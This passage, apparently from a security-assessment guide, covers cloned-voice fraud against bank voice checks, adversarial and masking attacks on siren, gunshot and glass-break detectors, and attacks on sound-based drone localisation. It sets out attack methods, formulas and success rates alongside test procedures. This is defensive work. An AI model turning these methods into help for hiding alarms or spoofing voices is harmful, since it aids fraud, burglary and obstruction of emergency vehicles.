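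Voice can also help with fraud screening, where a suspicious result leads to further checks rather than a refusal. The main difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls a day and ten of them use cloned voices. At an error rate of 0.83%, a detector would catch nearly all ten and flag about 830 genuine callers. At 24.84%, it would catch seven or eight and flag nearly 25,000 genuine callers. The bank could perhaps ask 830 people an extra question, but with nearly 25,000 false alarms a day it would soon ignore the detector or switch it off.

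Comparing callers with recordings of known fraudsters has a similar problem. With 1,000 fraudsters on the list and a false match rate of 0.01% per comparison, about 9.5% of innocent callers would match at least one of them. The bank would need a much stricter threshold than for ordinary speaker verification, which would make it miss more fraudsters.

The main objection to voice as proof of identity is that customers cannot keep their voices secret or replace them if they are stolen. Attackers can copy a voice cheaply, and detectors tend to miss copies made with the newest tools. Hong and colleagues conclude that voice alone is unlikely to protect reliably, and they recommend combining several authentication factors with better detectors.

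The two sides disagree less about using voice alone than about whether a matching voice should count in the caller's favour. A cloned voice is most useful to an attacker when a match lets the caller skip a stronger check. Acting only on mismatches, for example by asking an extra question, is the easiest policy to defend on present evidence, because a clone then only helps the attacker avoid suspicion. Even under that policy, call-centre staff may become less careful when the screen shows a match, whatever the official rules say.

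### What banks and public bodies do in 2026

NIST rules determine how far US federal agencies can rely on voice for online authentication. Banks have more freedom, and there seems to be no public count of how many still let a voice match unlock an account. Hong and colleagues' study offers a limited view of the industry, because two of its authors work at WeBank, a Chinese online bank. The study recommends multi-factor authentication, but as a research conclusion rather than a statement of WeBank's policy.

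Suppliers are moving from a single check at the start of a call to monitoring throughout it. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding continuous detection of fraud and automated agents. Continuous monitoring gives the detector more speech to judge and could catch a caller who passes the first check in their own voice and then switches to synthetic speech. Detectors can still fail on unfamiliar synthesis methods, and product launches are not evidence of how many banks use the technology or how well it works.

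A fraud at Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo group, again used a cloned voice to deceive a person rather than a voice check. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. The message said technical problems prevented Intesa from acting itself, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which draws on an investigation by Corriere della Sera. A caller then used the cloned voice of a lawyer the chairman knew personally, and emails followed with the account details.

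Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that thieves took €95 million after the chairman told his finance department to send the money. About €36 million is still missing. The two banks declined to comment, so the story rests on unnamed sources and the newspaper's investigation.

Neither account mentions a speaker verification system. The cloned voice deceived a man with authority to order transfers, and staff carried them out on his genuine instruction, so a better voice check on Fideuram's customer line would have made no difference. Calling the lawyer back on a known number might have stopped the fraud, as might a second person with a duty to question the payment.

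### Testing a particular system

A useful test begins with a list of what a caller can do after a voice match, such as hearing a balance, adding a payee or changing the registered telephone number. An apparently minor action can be the most dangerous on the list if it makes others possible. For example, a thief who can change the telephone number may later receive the codes that protect larger payments.

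The assessor then measures errors without an attack, over the lines and devices that customers use. The test group should include older people, people with colds and people with speech impairments, because an average can hide a group that the system regularly rejects. The assessor calculates separately how many people and attempts are needed to prove a low error rate.

The attacks should include at least the following:

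- Replays of ordinary speech and of any passphrase, through a loudspeaker and by digital injection if the system accepts files or streams.
- Clones from several tools, including at least one released after the detector's last training, made from both a few seconds and many minutes of speech.
- Adversarial audio aimed at the complete system, with the real limit on attempts in force and only the responses that an outsider would see.

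FIDO requires laboratories to check their attack material first, for example by confirming that a similar biometric system without a spoofing detector accepts it. The same precaution works for voice clones. If a clone fails an independent speaker check, it proves very little when the product rejects it too.

For each attempt, the log should record both component scores, the final decision and the number of earlier attempts on the same customer. The scores help engineers find the weak component, but the final decision determines the spoof acceptance rate. Testers need to keep results separate for each attack type and cloning tool. If a system accepts 1% of replays and 60% of clones from a free tool, the average of about 30% is wrong for both attacks, and an attacker would choose the free tool.

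After a rejection, the assessor also has to try the fallback questions, ask an agent for help and attempt to enrol a new voice.

The results then determine what a voice match can unlock. This is a cautious policy for a bank whose system has not shown a low spoof acceptance rate against current tools:

| Request | What a voice match is worth |
|---|---|
| General information | Nothing, because no identity check is needed |
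| Balance or recent payments | Supporting evidence alongside another factor |
| New payee or large payment | Nothing; the customer approves it with a registered device |
| New telephone number, device or voice enrolment | Nothing; the customer proves their identity afresh by another route |

A good test result can justify more reliance for a while, but it goes out of date faster than most security evidence. The assessor should repeat the clone tests whenever the supplier changes the detector or a much better cloning tool appears. The old recordings are worth keeping because a detector retrained on new fakes may start to miss old ones.

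## Testing detectors of sirens, gunshots and alarms

A detector of sirens, gunshots or alarms runs all day, whereas a voice authentication system runs only when somebody asks for access. Almost all the sound that reaches the detector's microphone comes from other sources. An assessor has to measure both how often the detector misses a real event and how often it raises a false alarm, because an attacker may want to cause either.

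### From frames to an alarm

A sound event detector outputs a probability p for each kind of sound in each time frame. Training lowers the cross-entropy of each probability, which is −log p if the sound is present and −log(1 − p) if it is absent. A probability of 0.9 for a siren has a cross-entropy of 0.11 when there is a siren and 2.30 when there is none.

A product needs a rule for turning a detector's outputs into an alarm. *Real-Time Emergency Vehicle Siren Detection with Efficient CNNs on Embedded Hardware* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a siren detector that runs on the Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and analyses audio windows as short as 310 milliseconds. To suppress brief mistakes, it can average the probabilities from successive windows and wait for several positive windows in a row. Waiting delays the alarm, which could be critical if the siren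 is short or partly blocked.

The alarm rule also affects how hard each attack is, and a rule that reduces false alarms can make real events easier to hide. Suppose a siren lasts 30 frames and the alarm needs three positive frames in a row. An attacker can cause a false alarm by changing three frames, but hiding the siren means turning at least ten positive frames negative, one in every three. If the alarm needs ten positive frames in a row, causing a false alarm takes ten changed frames and hiding the siren takes only three.

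### Hiding an event and inventing one

The two attacks also differ in timing. An attacker faking a gunshot can choose the moment and try again, while one hiding a real gunshot has to cover it as it happens, which is feasible for the person firing the gun. Someone who wants passing cars to miss an ambulance doesn't know exactly when it will come, so they would have to play a sound continuously. An attacker using a loudspeaker can only add sound. Cancelling a siren would require a copy of it in exactly opposite phase at the microphone, so in practice the attacker has to mislead the network while the siren is still audible.

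In *Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems* (2022), Ntalampiras digitally tested attacks on his network, which labelled sounds as city background, gunshot or car crash. The network was right 99.1% of the time without an attack. The most effective method for making it report a gunshot or crash that hadn't happened succeeded almost every time. The most effective method for hiding a real one succeeded about 15% of the time, even at the greatest strength tested. Ntalampiras suggests that sharp, loud sounds are inherently difficult to smooth away.

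The attacks altered the spectrogram directly, so nobody could have played them without first converting them to audio. The 15% may also reflect weak attacks, because it came from a method that takes a single gradient step, which usually does worse than taking many small ones.

Earlier work had found it easy to make classifiers miss a sound. In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019) attacked five networks using 246 recordings of 41 kinds of sound. Two iterative methods changed the label over 99% of the time, with perturbations more than 40 dB below the sound. White noise at 20 dB changed it 21% of the time. At most about 10% of the attacks transferred from one network to another, far less than in Torp and colleagues' later work with shared public models.

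Hiding an event is therefore not always hard for an attacker who has the model and controls the audio file. An assessor should measure the two attacks separately, because a detector may resist one but not the other.

### Mirage and Mute

In *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors that label every frame of audio. Their method inserts events into the output (Mirage) or deletes them (Mute). For example, a burglar might want to delete "door open" and insert "dog barking" while leaving the rest of the output unchanged so that nobody notices the tampering.

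Leaving the rest alone is difficult because the network uses context, so a change at one moment can alter the labels before and after it. Su and colleagues therefore use a loss with two parts:

minimise L_target(x + d) + α L_rest(x + d), with no sample of d larger than τ

L_target is the cross-entropy between the new output and the attacker's chosen values, summed over the target cells. L_rest is the same sum over all other cells, but it compares the new output with the original one. The weight α controls how strongly the attack avoids changing these other cells. The perturbation covers only the seconds the attacker wants to edit.

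Su and colleagues attacked CRNN, an older design that won a 2017 competition, and ATST-SED, a newer transformer. They had full access to both models and fed them audio files. They used 1,000 samples from two public collections, one cut into 25-second clips and the other made up of 10-second clips. Each edit lasted three seconds. For comparison, they also adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no second loss term and alters the whole clip.

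| Model and attack | Target frames changed | Other output changed | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN, Mirage and Mute | 81.81% | 5.18% | 20.16 dB |
| CRNN, Carlini and Wagner | 91.30% | 12.23% | 12.96 dB |
| ATST-SED, Mirage and Mute | 91.77% | 0.67% | 13.55 dB |
| ATST-SED, Carlini and Wagner | 99.11% | 3.57% | 9.32 dB |

Preserving the rest of the output makes the attack somewhat less successful. An attacker who only wants to silence an alarm, and doesn't care if other labels change, would succeed more often without the second term.

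The success rates count frames rather than attacks, and they combine insertions with deletions. A rate of 81.81% could mean that about four in five attacks worked completely, or that every attack left about a fifth of its target frames unchanged. If the attacker is trying to hide a siren, the unchanged frames might still trigger an alert.

The paper's main measure, editing precision, is harder to interpret. It is the share of all cells, target and non-target, that end up as the attacker wants, and it reaches 94.56% on CRNN and 99.11% on ATST-SED. The published rates imply that only about 2% of CRNN's cells and 3% of ATST-SED's were targets, so an attack that changed nothing would score about 98% and 97%. On CRNN, that is better than Mirage and Mute. The rates also imply roughly three stray changes for every intended one on CRNN and one for every four on ATST-SED, so the attack is precise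 only on ATST-SED, the newer model.

The SNR also makes the perturbation look fainter than it is, because it is calculated over the whole clip while the perturbation lasts only three seconds. If a 10-second clip is equally loud throughout, the ratio during the perturbation is about 5 dB lower. For ATST-SED, that ratio is about 8 dB at best, so the perturbation has more than a third of the sound's amplitude, which many listeners would probably notice.

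Su and colleagues did not play the attack through a loudspeaker. A room would spread the perturbation beyond the three edited seconds, into frames that the second loss term is meant to protect. Even mild processing weakened the attack. Replacing each audio sample with the average of three neighbouring ones reduced success on ATST-SED from 91.77% to 62.85%, and converting the file to a lower sampling rate and back cut it to 50.85%. An attacker could optimise for such changes, as others have done for speech, so these results do not show that the attack would fail through a loudspeaker.

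### Noise that anyone can play

dos Santos and Nilizadeh (2021), in *Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems*, started from what a burglar could do with a portable loudspeaker. They used white noise, traffic and voices, none of it computed from a model's gradients.

One paper's gunshot classifier was right 99% of the time on 150 gunshots and 150 other sounds. Digitally added white noise, at 5% of the level of the recording's loudest sample, reduced its accuracy to 59%. A classifier that never reported a gunshot would score 50% on this test. The precision and recall figures suggest that the classifier still got the other sounds right but detected only about 18% of the gunshots. That would make the attack's success rate about 82% at this noise level, although the paper's abstract gives it as nearly 100%.

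A gunshot fades quickly, so noise much quieter than its peak can soon be louder than its tail. The classifier was also trained only on clean recordings. After dos Santos and Nilizadeh added noisy examples to the training data, it scored at least 98% at every noise level they tested. Its original failure therefore came from a gap in training, and does not show that noise defeats gunshot detectors in general so easily.

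The physical test used Google Nest speakers and displays, which at the time could listen for breaking glass. The researchers broke 48 bottles, cups and plates near them.

| Sound near the devices | Detected |
|---|---|
| Real breaking glass, quiet room | 6 of 18 |
| Real breaking glass with background noise | 2 of 18 |
| Real breaking glass with white noise | 1 of 12 |
| Recordings of breaking glass | 0 of 15 |

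Even without an attack, the devices missed two-thirds of the breakages. Noise seems to have made this worse, but the difference could be due to chance because there were so few trials. An assessor of such a product would have to report the poor detection in a quiet room before discussing attackers.

Torp and colleagues' street and car recordings, described earlier, are a later physical test of computed attacks on non-speech sounds. The test used whole clips rather than frames, and research models rather than alarms on sale. The same study's digital results suggest that attacks that hide a sound succeed much more often than attacks that must produce a chosen label. Against Audio Flamingo 2, newly generated sounds overturned 69% of correct answers on one collection and 61% on the other, compared with the 8% and 31% given earlier for chosen labels. In another digital example, a small perturbation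 led a captioning system to describe police sirens as a woman talking.

### How well siren detectors work without an attacker

In *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021) at Baidu's autonomous driving unit reported that their system detected 99.16% of audio windows containing a siren 10 to 50 metres away. This detection rate, called recall, was 100% within 20 metres and fell to 95.21% at 90 to 100 metres. The team discarded recordings from farther away. They had mounted two inexpensive microphone units on the roof of a self-driving car and recorded 20 hours with a siren and 10 hours without, on city streets with the car and the emergency vehicle both moving.

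Recall does not count false alarms, and Sun and colleagues give no rate for them. Their accuracy on siren and non-siren windows together was 94.4%, lower than the recall at any distance. If the same model produced both figures, it must have falsely detected a siren in more than 5.6% of the windows without one. With non-overlapping half-second windows, that would be over 400 false alarms an hour, although many would occur together. Accuracy fell to 89.4% when one model also had to estimate the siren's direction and distance.

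The results for Giordano and colleagues' newer detector depend heavily on how it is scored. They tested it on about 1,000 ten-second clips, streamed as if live. Its best set-up detected 77% of siren frames, and 87% of the frames it marked as sirens were correct. It correctly classified only 19% of frames without a siren, but there were few of these because sirens filled most of each clip. When they scored whole events instead of frames, the result fell to 30%. A siren broken into several detections scores badly as an event even if most of its frames are detected.

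In a separate one-hour test with city noise and no siren, the system raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but a detector that averages three false alarms an hour would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in an hour.

Some of the detector's apparent mistakes were labelling errors. Giordano and colleagues listened to 287 clips that the detector had confidently classified as having no siren. Of these, 182 had no siren, although they were labelled as having one in the public collection. The scores above exclude those 182 clips.

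#### Microphones inside and outside the car

For *A Comparative Analysis of Interior vs. Exterior Vehicle Microphone Placement*, Castorena, Banchero and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic from a parked car with microphones inside and outside. The cabin was quiet in one session and had conversation, a radio and phone use in the other. The table shows the share of siren clips that each of three kinds of network detected.

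| Network | Outside, quiet cabin | Inside, quiet cabin | Outside, noisy cabin | Inside, noisy cabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 76% | 38% | 54% | 18% |
| YOLO | 63% | 41% | 40% | 8% |
| CRNN | 76% | 52% | 51% | 11% |

All three networks missed more sirens when the microphone was inside the car, because the car's body blocks outside sound. The two sessions captured different sirens, so cabin noise may not explain the whole difference. The car was also parked, so the outside microphones picked up no wind noise from driving. Even so, a detector with its microphone in the cabin may miss most sirens when the radio is on, even without an attacker.

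#### Unfamiliar sirens

Sirens come in three main patterns: two alternating tones, a slow rise and fall (wail) and a fast one (yelp). The details vary between countries and even between sirens of the same type. Damiano, Dietzen and van Waterschoot (2024), in *Frequency Tracking Features for Data-Efficient Deep Siren Identification*, trained networks on one collection of sirens and traffic noise and tested them on another. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of detections that are correct) with recall R:

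F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A standard spectrogram network scored 0.98 on new recordings from the collection it was trained on and 0.79 on the other collection. Adding training data from the same source barely improved the score on the other collection, which was already 0.78 after training on only nine recordings.

Damiano and colleagues' alternative uses a filter that tracks the strongest tone as it rises and falls. The network receives only that tone's pitch and its share of the total power, so it has less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of one set of recordings. The method also scored 0.98 on its own collection, but 0.86 on the other. The background noise differed between the collections too, so unfamiliar sirens may account for only part of either drop. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore needs checking with local sirens and traffic.

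### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector makes one decision a second and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of windows without a siren. An hour has 3,600 windows, so it gives about 3.6 false alarms an hour. Now suppose that one window in 10,000 contains a siren and that the detector never misses one. In 10,000 windows there will be one correct alarm and about ten false ones:

share of alarms that are real = 1 / (1 + 0.001 × 9,999) ≈ 9%

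Suppose one in 10,000 one-second audio windows contains a target sound. A detector that catches every target sound but raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other windows will produce about ten false alarms for each real one. Its recall is already perfect, so only a lower false alarm rate can improve this ratio. For half the alarms to be real, that rate has to fall to one window in 10,000, or about one false alarm every three hours.

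The result looks even worse when counting whole events instead of windows. A siren that is audible for 20 seconds fills 20 windows, so if one window in 10,000 contains a siren, there is one siren about every 56 hours. During that time the detector produces about 200 false windows. If each false window triggers a separate alarm, only about one alarm in 200 is real. Gunshots are even rarer than sirens in most places.

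The assessor has to measure the false alarm rate over many hours of ordinary sound, using the product's own alarm rule, because errors in successive windows are not independent. A car alarm that sounds like a siren in one second will probably sound like one in the next. If the false positive rate for a single window is 0.001 and the product waits for three positive windows in a row, cubing that rate gives a false alarm probability of one in a billion, which is too low because it assumes independent errors.

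### Replaying a genuine siren

When an attacker plays a recorded siren at a car, the classifier is correct to label it "siren", because its task is to decide whether the sound contains one. The mistake comes in the next step, when the system assumes that a siren means an emergency vehicle. Better training, a larger network or certified robustness would not prevent this attack, and higher recall makes it more reliable.

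Sun and colleagues fitted a siren to a second test car of their own so that they would know the siren's exact position. Their 99.16% recall is therefore also the rate at which a siren on an ordinary car triggered the detector.

Spoofing detectors for speech check for traces of a loudspeaker, but electronic sirens are themselves loudspeakers playing an artificial tone, so such traces are poor evidence of fraud. They are more useful for gunshots and breaking glass. A small loudspeaker cannot reproduce the sudden pressure of a real shot, and the Nest devices ignored all 15 recordings of breaking glass. If they had detected recordings as often as real glass, about one time in three, they would have missed all 15 in only about two of every 1,000 such tests. By contrast, dos Santos and Nilizadeh's own classifier recognised all 75 recordings of real breakages when it received them as files. A detector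 that resists replay through a loudspeaker may therefore accept the same recording when it is injected digitally.

Other sensors can help confirm whether a detected siren, gunshot or alarm is real, but the assessor first needs to know how easily a replayed recording triggers the detector on its own.

### A test procedure

The assessor first defines what counts as an alarm and how soon it must come, based on the output of the complete product, including its smoothing and waiting rules. The ordinary performance test comes next and needs all three siren patterns, local sirens that the supplier did not use in training, the real microphone position, and a range of distances and speeds. Someone should listen to every recording the detector appears to get wrong, in case the label is wrong. The assessor then measures the false alarm rate on many hours of recordings that contain no target events but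 do include car alarms, reversing beepers, music and fireworks.

Four attack tests follow.

| Test | What the tester does | Result that counts against the system |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Adds a computed perturbation to a real event | No alarm within the time allowed |
| False triggering | Alters or generates a harmless sound so that the model labels it as an event | Any alarm |
| Plain replay | Plays an unaltered recording of a genuine siren, shot or alarm | Any alarm that the system treats as a real emergency |
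| Masking | Plays loud noise during a real event | No alarm within the time allowed |

Tests for suppression and false triggering follow the same order as the speech tests: attacks on the model itself, attacks built on related public models, and then playback through loudspeakers. Mirage and Mute is a sensible starting point where people or software check the detector's output for oddities. Where there is no such check, an attack without that paper's second loss term is the harder test. The attacks should include newly generated sounds as well as small perturbations. An attack succeeds if it causes a missed or false alarm, and the share of changed frames should be recorded only to help explain that result.

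Playback equipment can affect the result, so a single playback is weak evidence, whether it succeeds or fails. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, which studied speaker verification, used three loudspeakers costing from about $50 to $300 and three phones as microphones, but simplified distance and angle. An installed detector has a fixed microphone, so the tester can vary the loudspeaker, distance and angle instead.

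As with speech, the tester also plays each event without the perturbation. If the detector ignores this playback, as the Nest devices would have done, the tester has to produce a real event, such as breaking glass, and play only the perturbation from the loudspeaker. For false triggering, the tester needs to play the unaltered harmless sound as a control.

Plain replay tests should use several recordings, volumes and loudspeakers, with the loudspeakers both still and moving. For a vehicle, the tests should include a siren played from the pavement, from another car and from a phone inside the cabin. If the detector accepts audio files or a network stream, the tester injects the same recordings digitally.

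In the masking test, the loudspeaker's position matters as much as its power. Sound in the open loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so a loudspeaker 2 metres from the microphone has an advantage of about 28 dB over an equally powerful siren 50 metres away. The noise should include the frequencies that the detector uses. Sun and colleagues' system, for instance, filters out everything below 500 Hz and above 1,800 Hz, so a low rumble would be a poor test of it. A detector whose filter follows the strongest tone also needs a test with a loud steady tone, which might draw the filter away from the siren. The tester raises the volume in steps and records the level at which the detector first misses an event, and whether the product reports that it can no longer detect sounds reliably.

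Testers should run trials with sirens or gunfire on a closed site and warn the police and neighbours first, because a false trigger may otherwise send officers to respond to a test.

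## Testing vehicles, drones and robots that navigate by sound

A car may detect every siren correctly and still fail to move out of an ambulance's way. Assessors testing a machine that moves therefore have to trace each error from the microphone to the wheels or rotors and find where the error stops propagating.

### From sound to motion

After detecting a siren, a driverless car estimates the siren's direction, combines this estimate with data from its cameras and other sensors (fusion), plans a response and moves. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) reviews 121 papers and traces how errors pass through steps like these in cars, ground robots and drones. It does not cover microphones used for listening, so the table below extends its reasoning to sirens.

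| Stage | What can absorb an error | What can make it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Waiting for several positive windows | A false sound that goes on for longer than the wait |
| Direction | A map that shows no road where the siren seems to be | Echoes, or a microphone out of place |
| Fusion | Another sensor that covers the same spot | A rule that trusts whichever sensor raises an alarm |
| Tracking and prediction | Smoothing over brief errors | A lasting error, which the software projects into the future |
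| Planning and movement | A mild response, such as slowing down | Hard braking or a sudden change of lane |

Tracking software links detections over time. It tolerates an occasional mistake but can magnify one that persists. In a demonstration on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car and started a new track for the supposed motorcycle. The new track had too little history for the next stage to predict where the vehicle was heading, even though the vehicle had stayed in plain view.

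The demonstration used research software, and production systems can behave differently. For example, Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo smooths the paths of objects and may make no prediction for one that is barely moving, which would stop a published attack that relies on a false prediction for a parked car. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or position-finding in the review, researchers had tested only four on a system that combined several sensors. The review also leaves out driving systems in which one large network turns sensor data directly into steering, and which may have no separate stages to inspect.

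Sensor fusion is harder for sirens than for obstacles. If the lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) detects a car ten metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong. But the microphones may correctly pick up a siren while the cameras show nothing, because the ambulance is round the corner. A car that waits until it sees the ambulance loses the main advantage of hearing it, but a car that pulls over for any siren will also pull over for a recording. A compromise is to let a siren alone trigger only responses that cause little disruption if the siren is false, such as not entering a junction.

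### Waymo's microphones

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, described its cars' external microphones in *Beginning fully autonomous operations with the 6th-generation Waymo Driver* (February 2026). The microphones, called External Audio Receivers (EARs), are placed around the car's central sensor dome to reduce wind interference at high speed when detecting sirens and their direction. They also pick up the sound of railway crossings. According to Waymo, the car can often detect a siren and its direction of travel before its cameras, lidar or radar detect the vehicle.

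This product announcement gives no detection range, false alarm rate or results under attack. It also omits how much weight a siren carries when the other sensors have detected nothing, which is probably what an assessor would most want to know.

Other developers may have little data for training vehicles to make such decisions. Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026) note in *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* that large driving datasets rarely include sound. Vehicle systems that learn from data have therefore had few examples of sirens from hidden vehicles.

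### How much time a siren gives

Suppose a car has stopped at a junction and an ambulance is approaching from behind at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). If the car first detects the siren when the ambulance is 50 metres away, it has 2.5 seconds before the ambulance arrives, compared with 15 seconds if it detects the siren at 300 metres.

It cannot use all of that time. Say the detector needs 1 second of siren to raise an alarm, the planner needs 0.5 seconds to find a safe gap and the car needs 4 seconds to move aside, or 5.5 seconds in all. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so a siren at distance D also reaches the car D / 343 seconds late. The car gets out of the way in time only if

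D / 20 − D / 343 ≥ 5.5

This requires a distance of at least 117 metres. Sun and colleagues tested sirens only up to 100 metres, so their results cannot show whether this car would move in time.

An attacker can therefore shorten the warning without hiding the siren completely. In the open, a siren is about 16 dB (20 log₁₀ 6) louder at 50 metres than at 300. Suppose a detector normally picks up sirens at 300 metres and needs them to exceed the background noise by a fixed margin. Raising the noise at its microphone by 16 dB then cuts its range to 50 metres and the warning from 15 seconds to 2.5. A test that recorded only whether the detector eventually found the siren would count this late detection as a success.

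The car's own movement also affects the warning time. If it is driving ahead of the ambulance at 10 metres per second, the gap closes half as fast and the warning times double. If the two are driving towards each other at these speeds, a 50-metre gap closes in 1.7 seconds.

### Working out where a siren is

To find the direction of a sound, the system compares when it reaches different microphones. If two microphones sit side by side a distance b apart, and a distant siren is at an angle θ from straight ahead, the arrival times differ by

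τ = b sin θ / c

where c is the speed of sound. With the microphones 20 centimetres apart, an error of one centimetre in the measured path difference makes a siren straight ahead appear about 3 degrees to one side.

Seegert, Taupitz and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Calibration of a Vehicle-Mounted Microphone Array for Autonomous Driving*, fitted eight microphones low on the body of a full-size van. They used them to estimate the direction of a loudspeaker that someone carried past the parked van at a distance of 6 to 10 metres. The median error was 1.9 degrees, and 98% of the estimates were within 10 degrees of the true direction. When the team repeated the calculation with one-centimetre errors in the microphone positions, the median error rose to 5.5 degrees. At 50 metres, the smaller error would shift a siren's estimated position sideways by less than 2 metres, and the larger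 one by nearly 5 metres, which is more than the width of a lane.

Sound has to bend around the van's body to reach the microphones on the far side, which delays and weakens it, so the team used only the four front microphones in this test. To find the microphones' exact positions, the team had burst balloons around the van, locating the balloons with lidar and recording the bursts with the microphones. A knock or a repair can invalidate this calibration, so an assessor should repeat the direction test afterwards.

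Distance is harder to judge by sound than direction. In *AcousticBEV*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 32 microphones on a car's roof to locate moving vehicles within 30 metres. The car with the microphones stood still or drove at up to 50 km/h. They counted a vehicle as found only if the estimate was within 5 degrees and 5 metres of its true position. The F1 score was 47.7% in scenes with at most one vehicle and 45.1% in scenes with two or three. When they ignored distance, the scores rose to 56.3% and 52.1%. Sirens are much louder than engines and tyres, so a siren detector may well do better, but a supplier who claims to measure distance by sound should have to provide test results that support the claim.

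Knowing the direction of a siren gives the car some protection against replay attacks, because a siren that comes from a shop doorway is suspicious. But the siren of an ambulance in a side street may reach the car by reflection and seem to come from the same doorway, so an odd direction is a reason for caution but doesn't prove an attack.

### Driverless cars that obstruct first responders

On 8 July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sent a public letter to developers of driverless cars. The agency had found "a clear pattern" of these cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, called the inability to detect and respond to such situations a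 "functional insufficiency". He said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and told developers to concentrate their resources on the problem immediately.

NHTSA did not report these incidents as attacks. Its letter does not mention microphones or sirens, and a camera could detect every cue it lists, so the incidents do not show that the microphones were at fault. A car that blocks an ambulance may have failed to detect the siren and lights, or it may have detected both and then stopped in the wrong place. Only the vehicle's records could show which happened.

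Eight days later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the US government was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Such requirements would apply to the car's behavior, regardless of which stage caused the mistake.

### Emergency lights can blind the cross-check

Emergency lights can disrupt the software that interprets camera images, so a camera may not reliably confirm a siren. For *PaniCar* (2025), Feldman, Shams and colleagues used seven driver-assistance cameras, including one in a Tesla Model 3, to film a car with emergency lights. They then ran the footage through four openly available object detectors. In the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on. In one pair of frames, the score was 0.98 with the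 lights off and 0.03 with them on.

Flare caused the swings in the detectors' confidence by changing the colours of the car in the picture. The swings followed the rhythm of the flashing and were worst in the dark. Three tracking programs did not make up for the lost detections. With red and blue lights, one detector's confidence was below 0.4 in a fifth of the frames, while blue lights alone had little effect on it.

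Sixteen crashes of Teslas on Autopilot into parked emergency vehicles prompted the study. Feldman and colleagues did not have Tesla's detector, so they could not establish what caused those crashes. They note that driver distraction was a primary cause. NHTSA told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights.

Anyone who relies on a camera to back up the microphones has to allow for the camera missing more ambulances in some conditions. If the microphones and cameras each miss 10% of ambulances, and their misses are unrelated, both fail together 1% of the time. But if the cameras miss 40% of ambulances that are flashing their lights at night, while the microphones still miss 10%, both fail on 4% of those, even with unrelated misses. An average over day and night would hide this higher rate.

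Feldman and colleagues measured whether software detected the car, not whether it detected the flashing lights. A network trained to detect the lights might do better, but it would also be easy to fool. The team bought its lights from Amazon and AliExpress, so an attacker with a recorded siren could cheaply buy lights to corroborate it.

They also propose a remedy, Caracetamol, which removes the flare from each image and passes the result to a retrained copy of the detector, while the original detector processes the unaltered image. With two of the detectors, it raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lower end of the confidence range by 0.33. It was fast enough for live driving, but it doesn't address lights on vehicles that aren't ambulances.

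### A drone that finds its position by rotor noise

Sound is one of several sources of information for a car, but some experimental drones depend on it to know where they are. In *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization* (2025), Shor, Baskin and Bronstein attacked a system that works out a drone's position in a known room from the noise of its own rotors. The drone's microphones pick up this noise both directly and as echoes from the walls. The pattern of echoes depends on where the drone is, so a neural network can learn to work out the position from it. Locating a drone this way could be useful in the dark or where satellite signals don't reach.

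The attacker in this study has one loudspeaker in the room and full access to the network. Because the drone moves about, the attack has to be universal, with one repeating sound that works wherever the drone is. Shor and colleagues built this sound from sine waves:

p(t) = Σₖ αₖ sin(2πkt)

They used the network's gradients to find the strengths αₖ that caused the largest error in position. The frequencies k lay between 50 and 2,000 Hz and matched the rotors' cycle, because a different rhythm would have revealed the attack. They limited the sound to at most half the average amplitude and power of the drone's own noise.

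| Condition | Error in position |
|---|---|
| No attack | 4.87% |
| Strongest white noise tested, no attack | 14.7% |
| Strongest attack | 37.4% |
| Strongest attack, with the defence | Below 6% |

These are root-mean-square errors, scaled to the size of the room. If a drone is equally likely to be anywhere in a square room, a system that always guesses the middle would have an error of about 29% averaged over the two coordinates, or 41% measured in a straight line. An error of 37.4% therefore means that the drone has more or less lost track of its position.

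A loudspeaker in the middle of the room worked almost as well as one whose position the attack had optimised. In some cases, the attacker could also choose which false position the system reported, regardless of where the drone really was, but other attempts to do this failed.

The defence relies on the drone's control over its own noise. Let r(t) be the rotor noise at a microphone and p(t) the attacker's sound there. By shifting the phase of all its rotors, the drone can delay its own noise by j time steps without affecting the attacker's sound. At time j, the microphone then receives r(0) + p(j). Without the delay, it received r(0) + p(0) at time 0. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

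p(j) − p(0)

The rotor noise has cancelled out. Repeating this for every value of j recovers the attacker's sound, except for the unknown constant p(0). Shor and colleagues set p(0) to zero, which made little difference to the result. The drone can then subtract the recovered sound from what the microphone receives.

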